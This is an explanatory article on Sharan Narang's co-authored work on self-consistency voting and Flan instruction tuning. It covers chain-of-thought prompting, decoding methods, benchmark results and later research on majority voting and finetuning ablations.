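# Sharan Narang's co-authored papers on self-consistency and Flan instruction tuning

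## Narang's part in the two papers and the ideas they built on

Sharan Narang is a machine learning researcher who has worked at Baidu, Google and Meta. In 2022, while at Google, Narang co-authored two papers on language models, which are neural networks that continue a text by predicting what comes next. Both papers get much better results from a model that has already finished its long and expensive main training. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) has the model answer the same question many times and takes the most frequent answer. *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*, which Hyung Won Chung and 30 co-authors released in October 2022, trains the model further on about 1,800 tasks phrased as instructions. Researchers usually call it the Flan paper, after its collection of tasks.

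Neither idea is Narang's personally. Narang is sixth of eight authors on the self-consistency paper. For the Flan paper, dblp's *Sharan Narang*, an entry in a computer science bibliography, lists Narang 17th of 31 authors in the first version and 21st of 35 in the 2024 journal version. Seven of the eight self-consistency authors also co-wrote the Flan paper. The two papers built on two earlier ones, one that introduced chain-of-thought prompting (explained below) and another, from 2021, that was the first Flan paper. Jason Wei is first author of both earlier papers, and neither is in Narang's list of publications. Patent Leaderboard's *Sharan Narang*, a page in a patent index, lists Narang with 23 co-inventors on a Google chain-of-thought patent of July 2025.

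Author order is a poor guide to who did what, but there are direct statements of Narang's role in two other projects. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, the paper on Google's 2019 language model T5, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) credit Narang with some of the data sets and the code that prepared them, with preliminary experiments, and with co-leading the public release of the code. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), the paper on the model family of that name that Meta released in 2023, lists Narang among six people under "Technical and Management Leadership".

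Narang was second of nine authors on a 2017 Baidu study which found that deep learning models improve predictably with scale, and second of 67 on the paper for PaLM, the 2022 Google model on which the self-consistency and Flan results mainly rely. Narang's more recent work is about scaling and measurement. Narang was third author of *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues, 2025), which found that the best split of a training budget between model size and data differs for knowledge questions and for writing code. Narang has given no known interview or statement on AI risk, alignment or timelines. The closest is a paragraph in the PaLM announcement about documenting the risks of models trained on web text and guarding against malicious use.

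### Pretraining and finetuning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, a program takes ordinary text, mostly from the web, hides part of it, and adjusts the parameters so that the model gives a higher probability to the hidden tokens. The text doesn't need human labels, so the supply of training material is enormous. Raffel and colleagues built a collection of about 750 gigabytes of cleaned-up web text for T5, whose largest version has 11 billion parameters. T5 learned by filling in spans that the program had cut out of the text. PaLM and most later models learn by predicting each token from the tokens before it.

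Finetuning is more training of the same kind on a smaller and more pointed set of examples. The model starts from its pretrained parameters and the training program adjusts them further. What T5 added was a single format for every task: text goes in, text comes out. To get a translation, the user puts "translate English to German:" in front of the sentence, and the training target is the German sentence. To classify a film review, the input begins with "sentiment:" and the target is literally the word "negative" or "positive". Given an input $x$ and a target made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_U$, training raises

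$$\sum_{i=1}^{U} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

and this expression is the same for translation, summarising and classification. One model can therefore train on a mixture of tasks without any special parts for each, and the Flan work depends on exactly that.

Both 2022 papers improve results without changing the network's architecture. Narang, Chung and colleagues had tested such changes in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), which compared many variations on the Transformer, the network design that T5 and PaLM share, in one common setting. Most of the variations made no meaningful difference. Most of those that did help were either minor changes or had originated in the codebase used for the comparison, so the team suspected that reported gains may depend heavily on implementation details.

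### WT5: asking a model for its reasons

*WT5?!* (short for "Why, T5?") is probably the closest in spirit of Narang's other papers to the two from 2022. Narang is first author, with Colin Raffel as an equal contributor. Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) finetuned T5 to give a reason along with its answer when the word "explain" is added to the input. If the input is "explain sentiment:" followed by a review complaining of terrible acting, the training target is "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". Without the word "explain", the target is the label alone. Examples with and without reasons can be mixed in one training set, which matters because human-written reasons are expensive.

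The team tested the method on four data sets. In one, e-SNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The 11-billion-parameter model labelled 92.3 percent of the pairs correctly, compared with a previous best of 91.6 percent. To evaluate the explanations, the team showed 100 examples to paid raters, five for each, and asked whether the explanation supported the label. A majority said yes for 90 percent of the model's explanations, compared with 78 percent of the human-written ones that came with the data.

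That second comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the raters judged whether a reason fitted the label, which it can do without having played any part in producing the label. Narang and colleagues say in their conclusion that their method does not guarantee that the explanation gives the actual grounds for the prediction, and that the model could "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation". They also attribute some of the high automatic scores to quirks the model picked up from the human-written explanations, some of which were nonsense. In a set of commonsense questions, raters accepted only 16 percent of the human explanations and 30 percent of the model's.

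The problem is worse because WT5 generates its output one token at a time, starting with the label, so the explanation cannot influence the label. Narang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by another group that used the opposite order. That group trained one model to write explanations and a second to answer with those explanations as input, and accuracy on the commonsense questions rose substantially. Chain-of-thought prompting also puts the reasoning before the answer.

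WT5 was also an early test of how far a textual command carries over to new material. After training on explanations for e-SNLI only, the model produced explanations for a broader set of sentence pairs, and raters accepted 82 percent of these explanations. Moving to a different task was harder. To get explanations for the commonsense questions, the team had to relabel those questions to look like e-SNLI inputs and add a list of answer choices to the e-SNLI inputs to make them look like the questions. Neither change worked without the other. The model had learned to respond to "explain" in a particular setting, which falls well short of following instructions in general. Flan addressed this by finetuning on far more tasks, with the instructions in ordinary language.

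### PaLM, prompting and chain of thought

Narang and Chowdhery announced Google's new model in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* in April 2022. The model has 540 billion parameters, about fifty times as many as the largest T5. Google trained it with 6,144 of its own chips on 780 billion tokens of web pages, books, Wikipedia, news, social media conversations and source code. PaLM-540B is the largest of the four models Wang and colleagues tested, and it became Flan-PaLM after finetuning on the Flan tasks.

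With models of this size, finetuning was no longer the only way to get a task done. A user can describe the task in the input, or prompt, and let the model continue the text. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question. A few-shot prompt puts a few solved examples before the question, and the model tends to follow their pattern. Prompting doesn't change the model's parameters, so the examples don't affect the next conversation unless someone includes them again.

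Chain-of-thought prompting is few-shot prompting with the working shown in each example. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with a question about a car park that has 3 cars in it when 2 more arrive. A standard few-shot example would give only the question and the answer, 5. A chain-of-thought example also says that there are 3 cars already, 2 more arrive, and 3 + 2 = 5, before giving the answer. After several examples like this, the model writes out steps for a new question too. Each step becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next token, so when it reaches the answer, the text just before it contains the sum it needs, such as "3 + 2 =". Wang and colleagues used the same eight handwritten examples, taken from the original chain-of-thought paper, for all their arithmetic tests.

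Such written steps are more plausible than WT5's explanations as a record of how the model got its answer, because they come before the answer and can influence it. But the warning from 2020 still applies, since the method doesn't check that the answer follows from the steps or that the steps are the reason for it.

How well chain-of-thought prompts work depends heavily on the model. Using these prompts and taking one answer per question, Wang and colleagues tested several models on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths word problems. UL2, with 20 billion parameters, got 4.1 percent correct, LaMDA, with 137 billion, got 17.1 percent, and PaLM got 56.5 percent. Size is surely part of the explanation, but it doesn't explain the gap between two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, which scored 14.6 and 60.1 percent. Wang and colleagues describe both as having 175 billion parameters. The better version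 slightly outscored PaLM, which is larger.

GSM8K is one of three benchmarks that matter for the two papers. Narang and Chowdhery gave PaLM's score on it as 58 percent, a little above the figure that Wang and colleagues used, and set it against two others. The previous best was 55 percent, from a GPT-3 model that had needed finetuning on 7,500 problems plus a calculator and a separate program to check solutions. Children of 9 to 12, for whom the questions are meant, solve about 60 percent on average. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects and leans more on knowledge. BBH, or BIG-Bench Hard, is a selection of 23 difficult tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 150 tests for language models. Touvron and colleagues later put the scores of several models side by side, all with few-shot prompts:

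| Benchmark | What it tests | PaLM-540B | Llama 2 70B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school maths problems | 56.5 | 56.8 | 92.0 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 69.3 | 68.9 | 86.4 |
| BBH | 23 hard BIG-bench tasks | 52.3 | 51.2 | not given |

The PaLM column shows roughly how well models performed before self-consistency and Flan. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, was well ahead of PaLM within a year, so these numbers are for comparing the two methods with their own starting point. The Llama column helps show how much size alone explains. The Llama model has about an eighth of PaLM's parameters but matched it almost exactly after training on 2 trillion tokens instead of 780 billion.

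### Greedy decoding and sampling

There is one more choice between a model and its score, and it is easy to overlook. A language model doesn't directly output text. At each step it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a separate procedure, the decoding method, has to pick one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token:

$$y_i = \arg\max_{v} \; p(v \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

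Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output every time. Sampling draws the token at random according to the probabilities. If the model gives "5" a probability of 0.9 after "3 + 2 =" and "6" a probability of 0.1, greedy decoding picks 5 on every run, while sampling picks 6 on about one run in ten. A setting called temperature controls how often sampling picks less likely tokens. Low temperatures concentrate the probability on the most likely tokens, and as the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

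Wang and colleagues note that researchers had generally thought greedy decoding suited questions with one right answer, and had kept sampling for open-ended writing. WT5 used greedy decoding for most of its results, and so did the original chain-of-thought work. But choosing the most probable next token does not always lead to the most probable answer. Suppose a model can begin a solution in three ways, and each beginning determines the rest. One has probability 0.4 and leads to a wrong answer. The other two have probability 0.3 each and lead to the right answer by different routes. Greedy decoding follows the first and is wrong every time, while a single random sample would be right six times in ten, because the right answer has a total probability of 0.6.

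## Self-consistency: sampling many solutions and taking a vote

In self-consistency, Wang and colleagues use sampling to look for the answer with the highest total probability, whichever routes lead to it. The user gives the model an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt, samples many complete solutions to the same question, and returns the final answer that comes up most often. If $m$ samples end in the answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$, the method returns

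$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

where $\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$ is 1 if sample $i$ ended in answer $a$ and 0 otherwise. The winner needs more votes than any other answer, but it doesn't need a majority. The written steps don't count at all. A small program reads off whatever follows the words "The answer is", which the worked examples in the prompt also use.

In principle, the probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of every reasoning path $r$ that ends in it:

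$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r, a \mid x)$$

This sum covers too many possible paths to compute directly, but the share of samples that end in $a$ estimates it.

In one of the paper's examples, Henry takes a 60-mile bike trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The question is how far he rode between the stops. With greedy decoding, PaLM subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40, which ignores the last 15 miles. One sampled solution computed 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20, which also gives 25. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that correct solutions agree on the final answer more than incorrect ones do, even when their reasoning differs, because mistakes tend to lead to different answers.

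### When a vote helps and when it hurts

Voting helps on a given question only if that hypothesis holds. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.40 and four wrong answers have 0.15 each. A single sample is wrong 60 percent of the time. But 40 samples give about 16 votes for the right answer and 6 for each wrong one, so the vote is right about 95 percent of the time.

Taking more samples makes the vote less accurate when the most likely answer is wrong. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.35 and one particular wrong answer has 0.45. Forty samples give about 14 votes for the right answer and 18 for the wrong one. A single sample is right 35 percent of the time, a vote of 40 samples about 24 percent, and a vote of 400 about 1 percent.

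Single-sample accuracy is nearly the same in the two cases, so it can't show whether voting will help. More generally, Gui, Chen and Shen (2026) argue in *Which Answers Agree?* that knowing which samples are right usually isn't enough to determine the vote's accuracy, which also depends on which wrong samples agree.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that with enough samples the vote settles on the model's most common answer, right or wrong. Accuracy on a benchmark therefore levels off at the share of questions whose most common answer is right. They measured this on stored samples from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had answered each of 500 competition maths problems 256 times. A single sample was right about 27 percent of the time. Voting raised accuracy to 45 percent by about 64 samples, and more samples barely changed it, although at least one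 of the 256 answers was right for 88 percent of the problems. The model gave the right answer more than half the time on only 20 percent of the problems. So for more than half of the problems the vote got right, the right answer won as in the 0.40 case above, because the wrong answers were split among different values.

Cases like the 0.45 one are also common, at least for small models on hard questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples per question from two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Compared with a single sample, voting lowered the expected accuracy on 57 percent of the questions for one model and 66 percent for the other. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2 to 36.9 percent and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent, because the count includes even tiny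 falls and a few questions gained as much as 66 or 70 points. On most of the questions where accuracy fell, the model would probably have been wrong anyway.

### The 2022 results

For each of the four model families, Wang and colleagues drew 40 samples per question, repeated the whole procedure ten times and averaged the scores. The comparison is with a single greedy answer to the same prompt. These are the GSM8K results, with the last two columns worked out from the scores:

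| Model | Greedy answer | Vote of 40 | Gain in points | Relative gain in accuracy | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2-20B | 4.1 | 7.3 | 3.2 | 78% | 3% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-001) | 14.6 | 23.4 | 8.8 | 60% | 10% |
| LaMDA-137B | 17.1 | 27.7 | 10.6 | 62% | 13% |
| PaLM-540B | 56.5 | 74.4 | 17.9 | 32% | 41% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1 | 78.0 | 17.9 | 30% | 45% |

The paper reports that the gains on arithmetic grow with model size. On GSM8K, the gain in percentage points grows with size and the share of errors removed grows even more strongly, while the relative gain in accuracy shrinks. The share of errors removed is probably the fairest measure for most purposes, since it doesn't overstate the gains of a model that started near zero or understate those of one that started near the top.

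But the gains may depend more on how accurate a model already is than on its size. The two GPT-3 versions have the same reported number of parameters, yet the better one gained twice as many points. The models with large gains were already fairly good at the task, as we would expect, because a vote can only select the answer a model already gives most often. UL2 got none of the questions right on a task of joining the last letters of four words, and it still got none right after voting.

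The pattern also varies between benchmarks. On MultiArith, an easier set of maths problems, LaMDA gained 23.9 points and PaLM only 4.6, because PaLM started at 94.7 percent. Voting still removed a larger share of PaLM's errors, about 87 percent against 50 percent for LaMDA. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, voting removed about 9 percent of UL2's errors and 8 percent of PaLM's, so only the final score increased with model size.

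Voting also helped on some tasks where chain-of-thought prompting had lowered scores. On e-SNLI, the sentence-pair task that Narang had used for WT5, PaLM scored 85.8 percent when it answered directly and 81.0 percent when it wrote out its reasons first. With a vote across sampled solutions, it scored 88.4 percent.

### Which part of the method does the work

Voting over 40 sampled solutions takes far more computation than generating one greedy answer, so other ways of using 40 attempts could in principle produce the same improvement. Several comparisons in the paper help narrow down the cause.

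Wang and colleagues found that weighting each PaLM solution by its probability, adjusted for length, scored about the same on GSM8K as a plain count of votes (74.1 percent versus 74.4). The adjusted probabilities were all close together, so they hardly distinguished right solutions from wrong ones. Without the length adjustment, the score fell to 59.9 percent. Another variant divided each answer's total weight by its number of votes, which removed the advantage of having more votes, and scored 22.1 percent, far below greedy decoding.

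Sample-and-rank, a common alternative, draws the same number of samples and keeps the one with the highest probability. It improved on greedy decoding by much less than voting did, which fits the finding that a sample's probability is a weak indicator of whether it is correct.

The samples also have to differ in their reasoning. The team put the eight worked examples into 40 different orders, decoded greedily each time and took a vote. This raised LaMDA's GSM8K score from 17.1 to 19.2 percent, whereas sampling 40 solutions to one prompt raised it to 27.7 percent. PaLM scored 59.6 percent with the reordered examples and 74.4 percent with sampling. Both methods count 40 votes, so the difference comes from how they generate the solutions.

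The comparison with beam search supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. Beam search keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step, and the results tend to resemble each other. With ten paths on AQuA, a multiple-choice algebra test, UL2 scored 16.1 percent from the top beam, 21.2 percent from a vote over the beams and 25.3 percent from a vote over samples. But AQuA questions have five options, so all three scores are near the 20 percent expected from guessing. On MultiArith, the two kinds of vote differed by only about one percentage point.

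Voting can also make up for bad examples in the prompt. The team replaced the numbers in the examples' reasoning with random ones, producing lines like "7 + 6 = 5", but left the final answers unchanged. LaMDA's score with greedy decoding fell from 17.1 to 14.9 percent. With voting and the same flawed examples, it scored 23.4 percent, higher than greedy decoding with correct examples. Voting also raised PaLM's score from 43.0 to 69.2 percent when the prompt had no worked examples, only a general instruction to reason step by step.

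### Agreement as a sign of confidence

The vote also gives the share of samples that agree with the winning answer, without extra computation. Wang and colleagues found that this share was highly correlated with accuracy on GSM8K, and suggested treating low agreement as a sign that the model has low confidence.

Later tests are less encouraging. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 participants in a graduate course drew 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4.1's samples agreed 89 percent of the time on average, but its majority answer was right only 48 percent of the time. Even when agreement was 80 percent or higher, 48 percent of the answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini had lower agreement and slightly higher accuracy. Because the participants hadn't recorded the exact model versions, Ding repeated part of the test with fixed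 versions and again found higher agreement in the larger model without higher accuracy.

The form of the question explains some of the difference from the 2022 finding. GSM8K answers are numbers, so two wrong solutions rarely match by chance. On multiple-choice questions with four options they often do, and Ding found that some of the agreement came from a preference for an option's position in the list. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, adds that no confidence signal can separate knowledge from a lucky guess. Althoubi measured how often a right answer had higher agreement than a wrong one, where 50 percent is chance. The result was between 92 and 96 percent for Alibaba's Qwen3 models on competition maths, and about 61 percent for Google's Gemma-3-12B on GPQA Diamond. Althoubi calculates that about half of Gemma's correct answers on GPQA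 Diamond were guesses, so no signal could have scored above about 74 percent.

Agreement on the answer is also poor evidence that the reasoning is correct. One of the paper's questions asks in which month Florida has the most sunlight energy available. PaLM's greedy solution gives the wrong answer, December, on the grounds that the Earth is closest to the Sun then, which is nearly true (it happens in early January). A sampled solution reaches the right answer, June, from the false claim that "Earth is closest to the Sun on June 21". Another sampled solution with a similar mistake adds a second vote for June. In a question about whether Albany, Georgia is the most populous Albany in the US, a sampled solution reaches the right answer with population figures that Wang and colleagues admit are "not exactly correct".

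Maths has the same problem. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a solution that sets up a completely wrong equation, solves it to get −827, and then gives the correct answer, 73, in the next line. A vote counts that solution the same as a valid proof. This doesn't matter much to someone who only wants the answer, but it matters a lot to anyone who plans to read the winning solution as an explanation or train another model on it.

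### Cost and stopping early

Sampling 40 solutions generates roughly 40 times as much text as sampling one. Wang and colleagues recommend starting with 5 or 10, which gives most of the gain. Using a fixed number is wasteful, because once one answer has 21 of 40 possible votes the rest can't change the result, and on easy questions the outcome is clear long before that. Adaptive-Consistency, a 2023 method, stops sampling when the answers agree well enough. According to Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, it cut the number of samples by up to 7.9 times and reduced accuracy by less than 0.1 percent. Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues (2025), in *CGES*, also take the model's confidence into account. Over five benchmarks, they reduced the average number of samples from 16 to 6.7 and kept accuracy within 0.4 points of the full vote.

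These rules depend on the samples being separate attempts. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) tested interrupting a single long solution at intervals to ask for the answer so far, and stopping once three confident answers in a row agreed. The answers were right 50.5 percent of the time, compared with 90.7 percent when the same solutions ran to the end. Three answers from one unfinished solution will repeat whatever mistake it contains at that point.

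A vote needs more samples when the top two answers are almost equally likely. The leading answer's margin grows in proportion to the number of samples, while random variation grows only with the square root of that number, so a gap half as large requires about four times as many samples. Extra samples therefore help most on close questions, provided that the right answer is slightly more likely than its rival.

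### Models trained to reason at length

In 2022 the model's reasoning was a few sentences that imitated the prompt. Newer models are further trained to write long solutions, in which they often check and correct themselves, so voting might add little. Loo tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same 500 competition problems that Bay and Yearick used. Accuracy rose from 98 percent with one solution to 99.6 percent with 15, using about 15 times as many tokens. Loo had another model pick the most consistent answer instead of counting votes, so this isn't quite the 2022 method. The improvement was small for so many extra tokens, but only two points were left to gain.

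Harder problems leave more room for voting to improve accuracy. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested open reasoning models on recent maths competitions, taking a vote among 512 sampled solutions to each problem. Voting raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B from 78.9 to 92.9 percent on HMMT 2025, a university-run contest for school students, removing about two thirds of the errors. It raised the accuracy of the small Qwen3-8B from 68 to 82 percent on AIME 2025, a US school competition, but used 100 million additional tokens.

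Althoubi tested the effect of long reasoning more directly with Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without it using the same parameters. In all ten comparisons, over five benchmarks and two model sizes, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the 32-billion-parameter model on competition maths, the chance rose from 30 to 49 percent. This weakens voting, which relies on wrong answers differing. But reasoning also cut the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 37 to 14 percent on average, and those are the only problems where it matters much whether wrong answers match. The two effects roughly cancelled. Across eight models, voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors on competition maths whether or not the models used long reasoning, though those that did made far fewer errors to begin with.

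### Better ways to choose

When the vote is wrong, the right answer is often still among the samples. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, took 16 samples from each of three reasoning models on 150 competition problems. The vote was right in 78.4 percent of cases, and the right answer was among the samples in 87.7 percent. A perfect judge choosing from the samples could have corrected 43 percent of the wrong votes. In the other 57 percent, no sample was right, so no method that only picks from the samples could have helped.

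An obvious refinement is to give confident solutions more weight. Fu and colleagues replace the count with a sum of confidence scores,

$$V(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} C_i \, \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

where $C_i$ measures how strongly the model favoured particular tokens while writing solution $i$. With scores averaged over the whole solution, this took GPT-OSS-120B from 97.0 to 97.1 percent on AIME 2025. Discarding all but the most confident tenth of the solutions, judged by their final stretch, took it to 99.9. However, the competition has only 30 problems, so the improvement is less than one problem, and the same filter lowered the model's score on HMMT 2025 from 92.9 to 88.9.

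In a larger test of weighting, Althoubi found that no weighted vote significantly beat the plain one across 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark. The weighted and plain votes picked the same answer 98.5 percent of the time. Althoubi used only eight samples per problem and didn't test filtering, so these findings don't rule out Fu and colleagues' better results. But they agree with what Wang and colleagues saw on PaLM four years earlier.

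Information from outside the model that wrote the solutions seems to help more. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) weights each vote by a score from a small trained checker, and this beat plain voting at every number of samples tested. With two samples, plain voting scored 70.0 percent, slightly below greedy decoding, because it has no way to break a tie. Weighting the votes raised the score to 72.7 percent.

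Ma and Zhang had the models write programs for the same problems, then ran the programs. When at least six of eight programs agreed on an answer that differed from the vote, they used the programs' answer. This corrected about 2.6 wrong votes per 100 cases and replaced no correct ones. Applying the same rule to eight more written solutions from the same model changed almost nothing.

Adding votes from other models is less reliable. When Wang and colleagues combined greedy answers from PaLM and LaMDA, the score was 36.9 percent, well below that of PaLM alone. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that panels of different models beat single-model voting on every benchmark that wasn't already close to its maximum. Ma and Zhang, however, found no clear advantage over using the more accurate model in each pair. The models' relative strength probably explains much of the difference between these results,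 since a weak model adds errors as well as variety.

All of these methods need final answers that a program can compare. Two good summaries of an article will almost never match word for word, so a plain count would give each of them one vote. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (2023) instead puts all the responses into a new prompt and asks the model to pick the most consistent one. *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (2026) converts each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and looks for the region where responses cluster. Both still assume that good responses resemble each other more than bad ones do, which is much less obvious for open-ended writing than for arithmetic.

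## Flan: finetuning on about 1,800 tasks phrased as instructions

Flan changes the model's parameters once, and each answer then takes the same computation as before, whereas self-consistency leaves the model unchanged and uses extra computation on every question. This kind of finetuning, called instruction tuning, aims to produce a model that can follow instructions it has not seen before. Flan uses the same training objective as T5, but its inputs are phrased as instructions.

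### From labelled data to instructions

Researchers had already built hundreds of labelled datasets for testing language models, and Flan reuses them. Each dataset gets a set of templates, which are pieces of text with gaps for the fields of a record. Suppose a dataset of school maths problems contains this question: "Rolls come in bags of 6. Mina buys 4 bags and eats 3 rolls. How many are left?" The recorded answer is 21. Four kinds of template turn that record into four different training examples:

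| Template | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | "Solve this problem and reply with a number", then the question about the rolls | 21 |
| Few-shot | The same instruction, two other problems with their answers, then the question about the rolls | 21 |
| Chain-of-thought | "Solve this problem step by step", then the question about the rolls | "4 bags hold 24 rolls. 24 − 3 = 21. The answer is 21." |
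| Inverted | "Write a maths problem whose answer is 21" | The question about the rolls |

A program can fill in three of these templates from the record alone. The chain-of-thought template also needs written-out steps, which most datasets lack. Flan had only nine datasets with them, according to The Decoder's *Fine-tuning with instructions*, a news report on the Flan paper.

### Flan 2021

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) rephrased 62 datasets as instructions and finetuned a 137-billion-parameter Google model on them. They wrote ten templates for each dataset, up to three of which reversed the task. For classification tasks, they also listed the permitted answers in the input. Without the list, a model might spread its probability over many ways of saying "yes" and so appear to favour "no".

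The datasets varied greatly in size, so the team limited how much weight a large one could get. A dataset with $n_i$ examples supplied a share

$$p_i = \frac{\min(n_i,\, 3000)}{\sum_j \min(n_j,\, 3000)}$$

of the training mixture. A dataset of 30,000 examples therefore counted no more than one of 3,000.

Wei and colleagues sorted the 62 datasets into 12 clusters by type of task. For each cluster they tested, they finetuned a separate model on data that excluded the whole cluster, which is a stricter test than leaving out individual datasets. For example, the model tested on whether one sentence implies another was finetuned without any datasets of that kind. Tasks of a type excluded from finetuning are called held-out, and tasks of an included type are called held-in. Bosma and Wei (2021) report in *Introducing FLAN* that finetuning improved zero-shot results on 21 of 25 held-out datasets,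 and that the model beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of the 25.

Phrasing the tasks as instructions seems to account for part of this improvement, beyond practice on many tasks, at least for a model that will later have to follow instructions. When the team trained on bare inputs and outputs, or put only the dataset's name before the input, the model did substantially worse on held-out tasks. The method helped much less with tasks that already looked like ordinary text. On seven commonsense and pronoun-resolution tasks, mostly phrased as sentences to complete, the finetuned model beat the original on only three.

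### What Flan 2022 added

The Flan paper that Narang co-authored used a much larger collection, now known as Flan 2022. The most detailed source on it is *The Flan Collection* (2023), a companion study by Longpre, Hou and colleagues that Narang did not co-author. They count 1,836 tasks and about 15 million examples. Flan 2022 merges Flan 2021 with two other public collections, P3 and Super-Natural Instructions, and adds data for dialogue, programming and step-by-step reasoning.

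Flan 2022 also mixes zero-shot, few-shot and chain-of-thought templates in one training run, whereas most earlier collections used only one kind. It adds inverted versions of the dialogue, programming and reasoning tasks, with three inverted examples for every ten ordinary ones. The inverted reasoning tasks cover every arrangement of question, answer and explanation. In one, the model receives the question and answer and generates the explanation, which is close to what Narang's WT5 did in 2020.

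The task count overstates the variety. About 1,550 of the 1,836 tasks come from Super-Natural Instructions, but Longpre and colleagues gave that source only about a quarter of the training weight. They gave 46 percent to the Flan 2021 tasks and the new dialogue and programming data combined.

### Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM

Google finetuned T5 and PaLM on this collection to make Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM, and released Flan-T5 publicly. Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *OPT-IML*, list scores for several of these models before and after finetuning. They also include OPT, a model from Meta that they had finetuned on a similar collection of their own. The MMLU prompts contained five worked examples and the BBH prompts three:

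| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | BBH before | BBH after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 11 billion parameters | 25.9 | 54.9 | 29.5 | 45.3 |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 55.1 | 59.6 | 37.4 | 47.5 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 71.3 | 73.5 | 49.1 | 57.9 |
| OPT, 175 billion (Meta's collection) | 34.2 | 47.1 | 30.2 | 35.7 |

Before finetuning, T5 scored about as well as guessing on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question. Afterward, it matched a PaLM model more than five times its size. T5 had been pretrained to fill gaps in text, which prepared it badly for ordinary prompts, so part of the improvement probably comes just from learning to answer them.

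The largest PaLM gained much less on MMLU, 2.2 points. Published MMLU scores for the untuned model differ by nearly as much, with the Llama 2 paper reporting 69.3 and Iyer and colleagues reporting 71.3. The gain of 8.8 points on BBH is more convincing. *Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, puts Flan-PaLM's average improvement over PaLM at 9.4 percent, so the MMLU gain is well below average.

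Finetuning the 540-billion-parameter model took only 0.2 percent of the computation used for its pretraining, according to *Better Language Models Without Massive Compute* (Wei and Tay, 2022). Finetuning can also reduce the computation needed for later training. When Longpre and colleagues trained T5 and Flan-T5 on single tasks, as a company with one particular use might, Flan-T5 learned faster and usually ended with higher accuracy.

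### Removing one part at a time

Longpre and colleagues tested which parts of the recipe matter by finetuning the 3-billion-parameter T5 XL repeatedly, leaving out one part each time. They also finetuned it on Flan 2021 alone. MMLU and BBH are both held-out, and the team had removed MMLU tasks from Super-Natural Instructions to keep them out of the finetuning data.

| Finetuning data | MMLU, zero-shot | MMLU, few-shot | BBH, zero-shot | BBH, few-shot | BBH, zero-shot with chain of thought |
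|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Flan 2022 | 50.3 | 52.4 | 26.2 | 39.3 | 33.9 |
| Without reasoning data | 47.5 | 46.9 | 18.2 | 30.0 | 18.2 |
| Without inversion | 41.7 | 41.2 | 18.4 | 24.2 | 15.7 |
| Without balanced sources | 45.4 | 45.8 | 15.1 | 24.3 | 13.8 |
| Without few-shot templates | 47.3 | 38.7 | 27.6 | 30.8 | 18.6 |
| Flan 2021 only | 41.4 | 34.8 | 28.1 | 28.3 | 26.0 |

A model trained without few-shot prompts, which include worked examples, scored 47.3 on MMLU when tested without examples and 38.7 when tested with them. After training on both kinds of prompt, the model scored slightly higher with examples than without. In a separate test, making just 5 percent of the training prompts few-shot clearly improved zero-shot scores too.

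Removing inversion lowered zero-shot MMLU by 8.6 points, the largest drop on that benchmark, but did not change zero-shot scores for held-in tasks. This fits the idea that inverted tasks add variety, which a model needs for unfamiliar tasks but not for familiar ones. The size of the drop is puzzling, though, because the older collections already contained inverted tasks, and the new ones came from the dialogue, programming and reasoning data. In another experiment, removing all the dialogue data lowered MMLU by only 0.2 points, and removing either the programming or the reasoning data lowered it by 0.5.

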